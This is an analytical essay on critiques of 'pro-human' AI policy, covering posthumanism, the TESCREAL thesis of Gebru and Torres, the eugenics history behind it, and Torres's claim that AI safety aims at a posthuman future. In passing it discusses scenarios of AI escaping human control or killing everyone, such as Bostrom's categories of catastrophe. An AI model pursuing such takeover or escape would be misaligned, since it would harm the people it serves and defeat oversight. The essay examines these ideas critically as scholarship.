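Almost everyone in AI policy claims to put humans first. Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, counts more than 1,600 academic texts on "human-centred" AI and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. Microsoft, Google, the World Bank and UNESCO use the phrase too. The phrase probably rules out very little if all of them can accept it.

A posthumanist would ask which humans advocates mean when they speak of "human values", "human control" or "human flourishing". An engineer who promises to give an AI "human values" has to decide what it should do when people's values conflict, and so far the staff of a few companies have made most of those decisions. "Human control" could mean control by voters, a general or a monopolist. Someone who promises "human flourishing" may have a particular kind of life in mind and regard people who live differently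 as failing to flourish.

In *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, the legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk (2025) gives examples of such language. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made "human flourishing" a goal of AI policy alongside deregulation. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission used the phrase 17 times in one conversation. Blaszczyk also describes "nominal legal humanism", in which officials put humans at the centre of a law but do little for them. For example, American judges say copyright exists for human authors, but publishers and other intermediaries usually collect the money.

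Blaszczyk was responding to an essay by Torres about people who welcome human extinction. He shared Torres's alarm but thought politicians and companies could misuse humanist language just as easily. He still wants the law to care for human beings. He wrote five months before the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so he wasn't judging it, and his criticism fits FLI's slogan better than its 33 principles. Legal liability and safety tests before release would bind companies, and FLI's principles against concentrated power at least begin to address which humans should be in charge. But signers endorse only "the spirit" of the list, so a politician could adopt the label and ignore the principles.

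In *Humanism strikes back?*, also written before the Declaration, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) warn that fellow posthumanists have welcomed generative AI too eagerly as a challenge to humanist ideas. They think it could revive those ideas, partly because people see human qualities in it. They want posthumanists to recognise that technology developing without human supervision differs in kind from the other non-human forces they study. Someone at FLI could agree with this, since the Declaration opposes AI systems that can copy themselves.

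Herbrechter opposes attempts to put humans back at the centre, which he mocks as "make the human great again". He is describing a general cultural mood, not FLI, but the joke would apply easily to a campaign that Steve Bannon endorsed. Yet Herbrechter also says that humans must not "argue themselves out of the picture", because they have a special responsibility to make decisions in the interest of as many species as possible.

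### Rights that depend on the word

Human rights lawyers have a practical reason to keep the category. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 applies to "all human beings", so a refugee can claim its protection without proving that she is intelligent, useful or a citizen of any country. Hannah Arendt argued soon afterwards that stateless people had gained very little from being merely human, since no government would enforce their rights. That is a good argument for stronger courts, but it gives refugees no reason to abandon the category.

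Excluded groups have often won support by asserting their own humanity. British abolitionists put the question "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" on a medallion in 1787, and striking Black sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs reading "I AM A MAN" in 1968. Braidotti acknowledges this history, noting that the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon wanted to rescue humanism from the Europeans who had betrayed it. She says humanists inspired great hopes of freedom and also took part in terrible crimes.

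Wolfe's argument suggests the reply that people who win rights by showing how closely they resemble the standard human may leave behind those who resemble it less. Herbrechter (2024), in *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans*, looks for solidarity without any theory of true humanity. He borrows from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought small similarities, such as "cherishing our parents and our children", were enough for solidarity. Many animals share such similarities too. But sympathy is selective, and a claimant the public dislikes needs a right that officials must respect anyway.

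Other critics worry about what happens if the boundary between people and machines loses its moral importance. Mark Carrigan, in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, fears that posthumanists may unintentionally help those who want legal personhood for language models. He also doesn't want to respond with a "reactionary humanism". He follows the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who argues that a humanism based on individual abilities will retreat each time a machine acquires one, and bases his own on human relationships instead. The psychologist Svend Brinkmann (2024), in *Persons in a posthuman world*, likewise argues for keeping the idea of a person, and blames his own discipline for failing to explain it.

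Carrigan's fear doesn't apply equally to all posthumanists. Hayles insists that intelligent machines remain distinct from people because their bodies are different and have no evolutionary history like ours, an argument a lawyer could cite against personhood for a chatbot.

### Vallor and the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor wants to improve humanism rather than abandon it, and she thinks people already undervalue themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts a conference in September 2023 at which she asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio why he kept calling AI "superhuman". She thought that a system without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence could solve problems faster than a person without being *more* than a person. In her view, calling such a system superhuman teaches people to measure themselves by speed and efficiency, and to forget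 the parts of human life they care about most. Vallor agreed with Bengio that dangerous AI urgently needs better governance, but thought he could say so without using the word "superhuman".

Bengio later signed FLI's October 2025 statement, and Vallor could make the same complaint about its use of "superintelligence". FLI can reply that it defines the term by performance on cognitive tasks, not by worth, and that a machine with no feelings might still outwit everyone. The large gains in AI capability since Vallor wrote don't refute her, because her argument depends on what machines lack, not on which problems they can solve. Her flat claim that AI is "dark inside" is weaker, given Schwitzgebel's doubts about whether anyone will be able to tell.

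Vallor shares many of the posthumanists' objections to the old ideal of the human, and disagrees with Hayles mainly about human agency. Vallor fears that talk of superhuman machines is eroding that agency, while Hayles thinks people never had as much conscious control as they imagined.

### Who should check a welfare decision

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that people must not hand judgment over to computers, even if computers would judge well, because doing so would mean giving up their responsibilities. Hayles replies that people have always made decisions jointly with instruments and with each other. She may be right about how decisions happen without refuting Weizenbaum. A ship's crew works together, using instruments, to find the ship's position, but the navy still holds the captain responsible if the ship runs aground.

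The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how this disagreement could affect policy. Over more than a decade, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded large repayments over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Software was only part of the cause. From 2013 the tax authority used a program to score benefit applications for risk, and Amnesty International found that foreign nationality raised the score. An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand but couldn't see why the program had flagged them. Humans were formally in control, much like the "rubber stampers" Blaszczyk warns about, so a rule requiring a human signature would have changed little.

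None of the five main posthumanist theorists wrote about this case, but their ideas suggest some remedies. An audit based on Hayles's work would examine the program, the staff and the repayment rules together, and measure which families lost money. Wynter's work suggests having parents on benefits help design the system and letting them veto the use of nationality as a sign of risk. The agency would also stop treating each claimant as a self-sufficient individual who can survive for months without income during an appeal. It would keep paying during a dispute and have to prove its case.

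Welfare-rights lawyers could support all of this without giving up the word "human". In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

A posthumanist would disagree more with Weizenbaum about *granting* benefits. If a program could reliably find eligible families who had never applied, Hayles's view gives no reason to make them wait for an official's approval. Weizenbaum would want a person to make the judgment even if the program did it better, though many poor families would probably prefer to get the money without the wait.

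Shared decision-making also makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else. The Dutch parents needed a particular agency to admit its mistakes and compensate them. FLI's principle that companies must not use AI as a liability shield would help people in their position if lawmakers extended it to governments. A posthumanist policy would need a similar rule.

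## Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AI development and AI safety

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres are as wary of transhumanists as the posthumanists are, but they rely more on mailing lists, donations and company histories than on theories of the human. They argue that the people racing to build AI and many of the people warning against it belong to a single movement descended from eugenics. FLI is one of the organisations they have in mind, so if they are right, people have a reason to distrust its claim to be pro-human.

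### The answer to the pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others warned about large language models. A stochastic parrot strings words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected FLI's use of the paper and argued that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and that companies were already doing real damage.

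They named three harms that the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated content. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide how AI develops, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to decide either. They wanted a say for people whom AI already affects, including gig workers, migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken.

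The statement blamed these omissions on longtermism, which it called a dangerous ideology. It described FLI as broadly in favour of a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and "trillions of digital people". This brought the ideological critique of AI safety to a wide public, and even the video game magazine PC Gamer covered the dispute. Its article *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* added that the Musk Foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

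In a footnote, the statement unfairly objects that FLI's letter listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic". "Potentially" is certainly a poor word for a practice that led governments to sterilise people by force. But the letter listed eugenics, along with human cloning, as something society had been right to halt, and therefore as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology.

The 2026 Declaration covers much of what Gebru and colleagues found missing three years earlier, and its preamble attacks a wish much like the one their statement attributed to FLI. FLI may have changed its mind or only wanted more allies, and the Declaration's text is consistent with either explanation.

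The statement's dismissal of powerful AI looks wrong now that general-purpose models far exceed GPT-4 and "human-competitive intelligence" is real in many kinds of intellectual work. Such systems can be dangerous whether or not they are "minds".

### Seven ideologies in one bundle

Gebru and Torres published their full argument, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked why so many companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it has no agreed definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects four definitions from the paper. One, from OpenAI's charter, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while another includes software with its own worries and feelings. A company could build a system that meets the first definition but not the second.

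Torres (2023) had already presented the acronym to general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in June 2023, and reported there that the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. In an interview with Sirius in *TESCREALism*, Torres recalled first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s, publishing a critique of it, and later becoming a transhumanist.

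The letters of the acronym follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared:

| Ideology | Beginning | Central idea | Prominent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to exceed human limits | Julian Huxley, Max More, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and lifespan should expand without limit, with the help of free markets | More, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
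| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon change the world too fast for people to follow | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People should train themselves to reason better, especially about AI | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
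| Longtermism | late 2010s | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and lists the four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating these ideologies as a bundle. They argue that the ideologies share roots and many adherents. Their followers expect either paradise or doom. Discriminatory attitudes are widespread among them. The ideologies also have great influence in the technology industry, where billionaires have given their causes enormous sums.

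The evidence for common adherents and influence is strong. Yudkowsky was an Extropian, a singularitarian and the founder of the Rationalist site LessWrong. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, and backed DeepMind after meeting its co-founder Demis Hassabis around the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a celebrated effective altruist. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting other people interested in it. Yudkowsky wanted AGI stopped, but Altman's remark supports Gebru and Torres's view that the people building AGI and those warning of doom emerged from the same community.

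Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, accepts part of this critique. Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives, and Yudkowsky thinks that building it will kill everyone, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whose agreement about elections, free speech and equality before the law would strike a medieval peasant. Outsiders to Silicon Valley may need a word for the assumptions that people there no longer notice.

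Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI but reject transhumanism. We can therefore infer less about someone's other opinions from their membership in one of the seven groups than Torres implies.

Torres has replied in a list of answers to common questions, denying ever having said that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList. Some effective altruists, for example, care about global poverty and have no interest in AGI. Gebru and Torres make a similar caveat in the paper, saying that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many people in the race don't hold them. This answers Brennan's objection, but it also limits how critics can use the acronym. If only some members of each group are TESCREALists, a critic has to show that a particular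 person or organisation is one, and membership of an effective altruist group isn't enough evidence.

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the grouping is arbitrary, and that anyone can discredit an idea by inventing a set that contains it along with many bad things, as people do when they smear moderate Muslims by association with violent ones. This would be a good objection if Gebru and Torres had picked seven unrelated beliefs, but the beliefs' common founders and funders make the set less arbitrary. Cosmism fits less well than the others, and Brennan considers it nearly a synonym for Extropianism.

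The TESCREAL label is hard to apply to the Declaration. Steve Bannon and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it without accepting the premises that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. FLI has a history in the movement that Gebru and Torres describe, but most of its new allies do not, so FLI's origins don't show what the coalition believes.

### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

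Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. In their account, a second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation instead of over many. They regard the TESCREAL ideologies as examples of this second wave.

Their most direct evidence is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism". In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", partly by controlling heredity. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. He had co-written a book in 1935 that attacked the Nazis' racial theories, but he still supported eugenics after the war. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, he wrote that radical eugenic policies were politically impossible for the time being and hoped that public opinion would change.

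Huxley was an important early transhumanist and a eugenicist, but his career is weaker evidence about the other six ideologies. Effective altruists draw far more on Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, which argued that people in rich countries should give much more to people in poor ones. Gebru and Torres connect effective altruism to eugenics mainly through later members such as Bostrom. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres adds a second root, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Its founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, was a devout Orthodox Christian who wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, an aim at odds with eugenic selection against people considered unfit.

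A better argument for continuity compares what eugenicists wanted with what some transhumanists want now. In 1998 the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended what he called "liberal eugenics", in which parents may choose their children's genes and the state stays neutral. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points, assuming much better genetic prediction than was then possible. Galton had a similar aim, but he wanted to improve the population as a whole, whereas liberal eugenicists leave the choice to each family.

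The difference matters a great deal to anyone California sterilised. Anders Sandberg's morphological freedom includes a right not to be changed by force, which would have ruled out the entire programme. But some objections remain even without force, because parents choosing freely could produce much the same population that a eugenic state would have planned. If most parents choose against deafness, fewer deaf children will be born, and those who are may find less support and fewer people who sign.

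The first part of Gebru and Torres's thesis has a fairly narrow basis. One branch of transhumanism descends from the ideas of a eugenicist and still shares some of his aims, although most of its defenders reject his society's methods. Little of this applies to someone who only wants to prevent an AI catastrophe.

James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh think Gebru and Torres have picked the worst forerunners of the seven philosophies they criticize. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", Hughes and Sennesh argue that each philosophy has had a progressive wing. The British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, for example, wrote about artificial wombs and redesigned bodies in the 1920s, and both became communists. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticism, especially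 of Silicon Valley's elite, but complain that condemning the philosophies wholesale discourages the left from thinking about the future at all.

Hughes and Sennesh also call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory, which is too strong. A conspiracy theorist usually claims that people are secretly coordinating, whereas Gebru and Torres cite published essays and announced donations. Even if their intellectual history is bad, it may be an honest attempt. Hughes and Sennesh make a stronger objection to the selection of evidence, because a historian who traced transhumanism only through Haldane and Bernal could make it look like a branch of socialism.

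Hughes and Sennesh want a left futurism to replace the elite's. They discussed it with the hosts of Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), who asked about the limits of "bourgeois futurism". Hughes's own answer, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), was that governments should regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone through public healthcare. This would deal with some of the unfairness of leaving enhancement to the market, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who think that offering to enhance people's intelligence is itself an insult to those who have less of it.

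### Discriminatory attitudes among adherents

Second, Gebru and Torres claim that the attitudes of the first eugenicists are "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. They quote prominent members and point to the support some have shown for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book notorious for its discussion of race and IQ.

Their worst example is a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom, then a student, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the email. Many readers found the apology inadequate because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was not his field. According to an extract that Bostrom later published, an Oxford University investigation concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was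 sincere. Other people on the list also ranked races, and Globaia notes that some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis.

Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people with less intellectual talent will have more children until the species becomes less intelligent. Bostrom took this idea from the eugenic tradition, and it was one of the main fears of the first eugenicists. But he largely dismissed the danger, arguing that measured IQ had been rising and that natural selection was so slow that new technology would make the problem irrelevant.

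A more recent example comes from effective altruism. Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". A person with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only those above 120 could gain them. People working on AI could score highly, while work on poverty or climate change counted for little. The Centre may not have adopted the score, but someone in the movement thought it would be a sensible way to rate people.

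These examples show that some influential members held racist or elitist views and that their colleagues sometimes tolerated those views, but they don't show how common the views are. Gebru and Torres looked for damaging statements by leading figures, and the same search would turn up such statements in most large movements, including the early socialist and feminist ones. Establishing that the attitudes are pervasive would require surveying ordinary members and comparing them with similar people outside the movement.

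Members also disagree publicly about these matters. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's email within days of his apology and said that all people count equally. In June 2024, after the *First Monday* paper came out, *The Guardian* reported that Manifest, a conference in Berkeley popular with Rationalists, had hosted speakers linked to eugenics or scientific racism. Some effective altruists who had attended complained on the movement's forum, and others defended the invitations on free speech grounds. An organisation that wants to be pro-human has good reason to ask which of these groups its staff and donors belong to.

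### From ideology to AI systems

Gebru and Torres's third and most ambitious claim is that the bundle's ideas shape the systems that companies build and determine who gets hurt. To support it, they need to show that the ideology caused the race to AGI, that the race caused the harms, and that the same harms wouldn't have happened anyway for other reasons.

Gebru and Torres have good evidence for the first step, at least for the early years. Researchers had hoped to match human intelligence since a 1955 workshop proposal, which came before any of the seven movements. But after repeated disappointments, most of the field avoided talking about that goal. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin revived it in 2007 with the first book on AGI. The term came from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI", and investors with similar hopes funded the work when few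 others would.

Commercial motives explain more of the race today than ideology does. Companies spend vast sums on general models because customers pay for them, and a chief executive who had never heard of Extropianism would have the same incentive. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, puts more weight on money and power. The institute, a research group that studies the industry's influence, argues that companies use the promise of imminent AGI to make the present course of AI seem inevitable. Companies could do this without believing any of Bostrom's ideas.

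Some ideas about intelligence did reach AI research from a disreputable source. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and the first version of their paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics. The statement responded to the uproar over *The Bell Curve* and included claims about the average IQs of different races. The definition mentions reasoning, planning and learning quickly but doesn't mention race, so a researcher could use it without accepting the rest of the statement. Still, it treats intelligence as one very general ability, and anyone who thinks of it that way will find it natural to build one system for everything.

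Gebru and Torres think that AGI can't be made safe because engineers can't test it properly. Their abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. If a company builds software to recognise disease in cassava leaves, for example, engineers can test it on 3,000 photographs from the farms where people will use it. If it makes no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such farms is below 0.1%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests.) This calculation only works if the test photographs resemble the ones farmers will take. Nobody knows what a representative set of tests would look like for a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone.

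Meta's Galactica illustrates the problem. In 2022, the company advertised it as a tool that could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do many other tasks. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

The argument is strong against anyone who declares a general system safe for every purpose, but weaker as a reason not to build one. A hospital can test a general model on summarising its own patients' notes and forbid other uses, much as regulators approve drugs for particular diseases. This wouldn't stop someone from using the model to write malicious software, so the worst risks would remain. But giving up general systems would also mean losing more than it would have in 2024, because the best ones now do many specialised jobs very well.

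Like Gebru and Torres, Anthony Aguirre of FLI wants tools instead of AGI, but they disagree about which feature is dangerous. Aguirre worries mainly about losing control, and would allow a very general system as long as it lacked either autonomy or high intelligence. Gebru and Torres object to generality itself because it prevents thorough testing. Aguirre might therefore accept a general chatbot that takes no actions on its own, while Gebru and Torres might accept a highly autonomous pest-control robot if engineers had tested it thoroughly on the farms where it would work.

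Brennan accuses Torres of wanting to end technological progress altogether, and quotes an essay in which Torres proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to survive. That is a fair answer to the essay, but Gebru and Torres ask for much less in their *First Monday* paper. They want engineers to keep building useful tools, such as translation software for a particular language.

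Gebru and Torres give concrete evidence of who is harmed. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter them out, and some said the work had left them "mentally scarred". LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images that companies used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Investors turned away from Lesan AI, a company translating Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although those companies' models handled the languages badly at the time.

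All this happened, but the link to eugenics is weak. Sama, the company that employed the Kenyan labellers, also moderated content for Facebook from Nairobi, and its moderators complained of similar pay and trauma, although their work was for a social network and not part of an effort to build artificial general intelligence. Cheap labour and weak regulation are enough to explain both cases. The large datasets are more closely connected to the pursuit of generality, since a developer who wants a model to handle everything has a reason to collect everything and no time to check it.

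Longtermism could make such harms worse by making them seem small. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If that is right, an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing such a future is worth 10⁴⁶ lives on average, which would outweigh the harm to all the underpaid workers alive today. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that, at least "in the first instance", people evaluating actions can often ignore effects in the first hundred or even thousand years.

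Brennan replies that people who work on AI safety don't reason this way in practice. They think AI may kill everyone within decades, which would matter enormously even if no future generations counted. Large effective altruist donors also divide their money between present and future people. Brennan says that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That holds if the risk of extinction is 50%, but if it is one in a million, the decision to work on AI instead of malaria depends on how much future people count.

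Gebru and Torres also argue that companies can escape blame for the damage they are already doing by calling themselves AI safety organisations and talking about hypothetical catastrophes. OpenAI and Anthropic are plausible targets, since they both warn about AI and sell it. The charge fits FLI less well, because FLI sells no AI and wants to make the companies legally liable. Its warnings might still draw public attention away from present harms, but that is an empirical question that can't be answered by tracing where its ideas came from.

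### When an idea's origin counts against it

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The history of statistics shows why this is a mistake. Francis Galton, who developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and his follower Karl Pearson, who gave it its standard mathematical form, were both eugenicists. Researchers who look for racial bias in AI use statistical tools from the same tradition, and nobody thinks this makes their findings racist.

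The claim that AI could escape human control also has sources outside the bundle. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about giving a machine a purpose that we don't really want. Stuart Russell makes a modern version of Wiener's argument. Even if every transhumanist had been a eugenicist, that would not affect whether Russell's reasoning is sound.

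The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own ideas. It traces their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, to Christian debates of the early and mid-twentieth century that quietly influenced the left. Even if this history is correct, it is no reason to think Gebru and Torres are wrong. But it does show how easy this kind of criticism is to make, since almost every modern idea has some embarrassing connections. John Maynard Keynes, for instance, helped run the Eugenics Society that Huxley later led, and few people on the left reject his economics because of it.

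Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, shares much of Gebru and Torres's view of Silicon Valley. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he criticises its visions of the future more directly, by arguing that they won't work. For example, he disputes the hope that moving into space will let economic growth continue forever. If humanity's energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold each century. Humanity would then need the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years, and of every star in the Milky Way roughly 1,100 years after that. Since nothing can travel faster than light and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, the growth would have to stop long before people could reach most of those stars.

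The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who has responded to Becker's book, comes from the tradition that Becker attacks. He edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) with Bostrom, and had argued in 2002 that humanity forfeits an immense number of possible lives by delaying the settlement of space. That kind of argument can survive Becker's calculation because it requires a civilisation that becomes very large and lasts a very long time, not one that grows forever. The calculation weakens the claims of investors who promise endless growth more than those of longtermists. Physics and engineering can at least help to settle this dispute, since it is about whether a claim is true.

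The origin of a claim does matter when people have to take the claim on trust. Most voters can't check an expert's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so they may reasonably ask whether the expert belongs to a small community whose members read the same books, fund each other's work and gain status by taking the danger seriously. Ten experts from such a community who agree provide less evidence than ten who reached the same figure separately. The right response is to check whether people outside the community agree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who built their careers in mainstream AI research, also came to fear human extinction, though by then they had read some of the community's arguments.

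A community's intellectual descent can also explain why it never asked some questions. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never develops its full technological potential. Suppose people decided early on not to become posthuman or settle other planets, cured most diseases, lived in peace for a million years and then died out. Many people would call that a success. A community that began with transhumanists would be less likely to ask why that outcome should count as a catastrophe, because its members had already agreed that humanity ought to go further.

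Gebru's own research shows that finding a system's flaws can depend heavily on who tests it. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' software for telling a person's gender from a photograph. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies could have run the same test before selling the software. Nothing suggests that longtermism stopped them, and a workforce with few black women is a more likely explanation than an ideology descended from eugenics.

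## Torres's claim that AI safety aims at a future without biological humans

Torres also objects to the goal of AI safety, and this objection does not depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Torres argues that AI safety researchers want to align superintelligence to bring about a posthuman future, and that *Homo sapiens* would die out in that future. If so, people who support AI safety to save humanity may be helping to replace it.

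### The argument in steps

Torres begins with history. Around 2000, transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI would turn people into posthumans, but they realised that the same technologies might kill everyone. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research. As Torres tells it, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it meant giving up the posthuman future too, so they looked for ways to make the technologies safe. The argument then runs as follows:

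1. An existential catastrophe is any event that prevents a posthuman utopia among the stars.
2. Aligning a superintelligence means making sure that it does not cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings about the posthuman utopia.
4. Biological humans would not survive for long in that utopia.
5. If AI safety succeeds, our species will therefore die out.

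Torres limits the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived" by people such as Yudkowsky who came to it from the study of existential risk. It doesn't cover people who joined the field recently to stop chatbots from helping terrorists. Torres belonged to the older circle from 2009 to 2019 and says the account describes what Torres believed at the time.

A simpler version of the argument appeared a year earlier in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025). Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but argues that if its builders could control it, they would use it to create posthumans who would replace us, so our species would die out either way. This version doesn't depend on a definition of existential risk, but it assumes that we know what the builders would do.

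### What Bostrom counted as a catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined such a risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention posthumans, but three of his four categories do:

| Category | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence |
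| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumans arrive, but realise very little of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over and suits itself |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Evolution erodes our core values |

The crunch is good evidence for Torres's claim. A permanent ban on superintelligence could cause a crunch if people had no other way to become posthuman. Scott Alexander still reasons similarly. In an October 2026 open letter that Torres quotes, he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

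But Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate people's thinking. In his example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. People can fear that without wanting to become posthuman. Bostrom counts both the loss of the posthuman future and the death of everyone as catastrophes, but Torres's first step mentions only the loss of the posthuman future.

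Torres could correctly reply that Bostrom's definition protects intelligent life from Earth, not *Homo sapiens* specifically. If every human died after creating posthumans who flourished, the definition would not count this as a catastrophe. It also fits Bostrom's own example badly, since a superintelligence that killed us would be intelligent life from Earth. He seems to have assumed that killing humankind would be a disaster.

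Bostrom did care about the people now alive. He suggested that a desirable posthuman world might include as many of them as possible, because many don't want to die. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a catastrophe, since almost everyone would have died by then. He left the question open, but his suggestion concerns the survival of individuals, who might all become posthuman, and not the survival of the species.

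Many people now use the term without any of this in mind. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, *Existential risk* (Bloom, Pace and colleagues) gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its examples before quoting Bostrom's definition.

### What it means to align an AI

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that runs a care home as its manager intends is aligned in this sense, whether or not posthumans ever exist. An AI that helps a dictator take over the world as the dictator intends is also aligned, even though it would cause an existential catastrophe. Alignment is therefore different from preventing existential catastrophe, but Torres's second step treats them as the same.

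Yudkowsky himself has described alignment in modest terms. In a 2023 Q&A with listeners of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, he said that engineers didn't know how to get a powerful AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the world, according to the *Transcript*. (The strawberries had to be identical down to the cells, which would take very advanced technology.) He saw this as the problem, rather than the risk that engineers would miss some subtlety of human values. By his standard, a system that made the strawberries and then stopped would be a triumph of alignment, and humans would still be biological.

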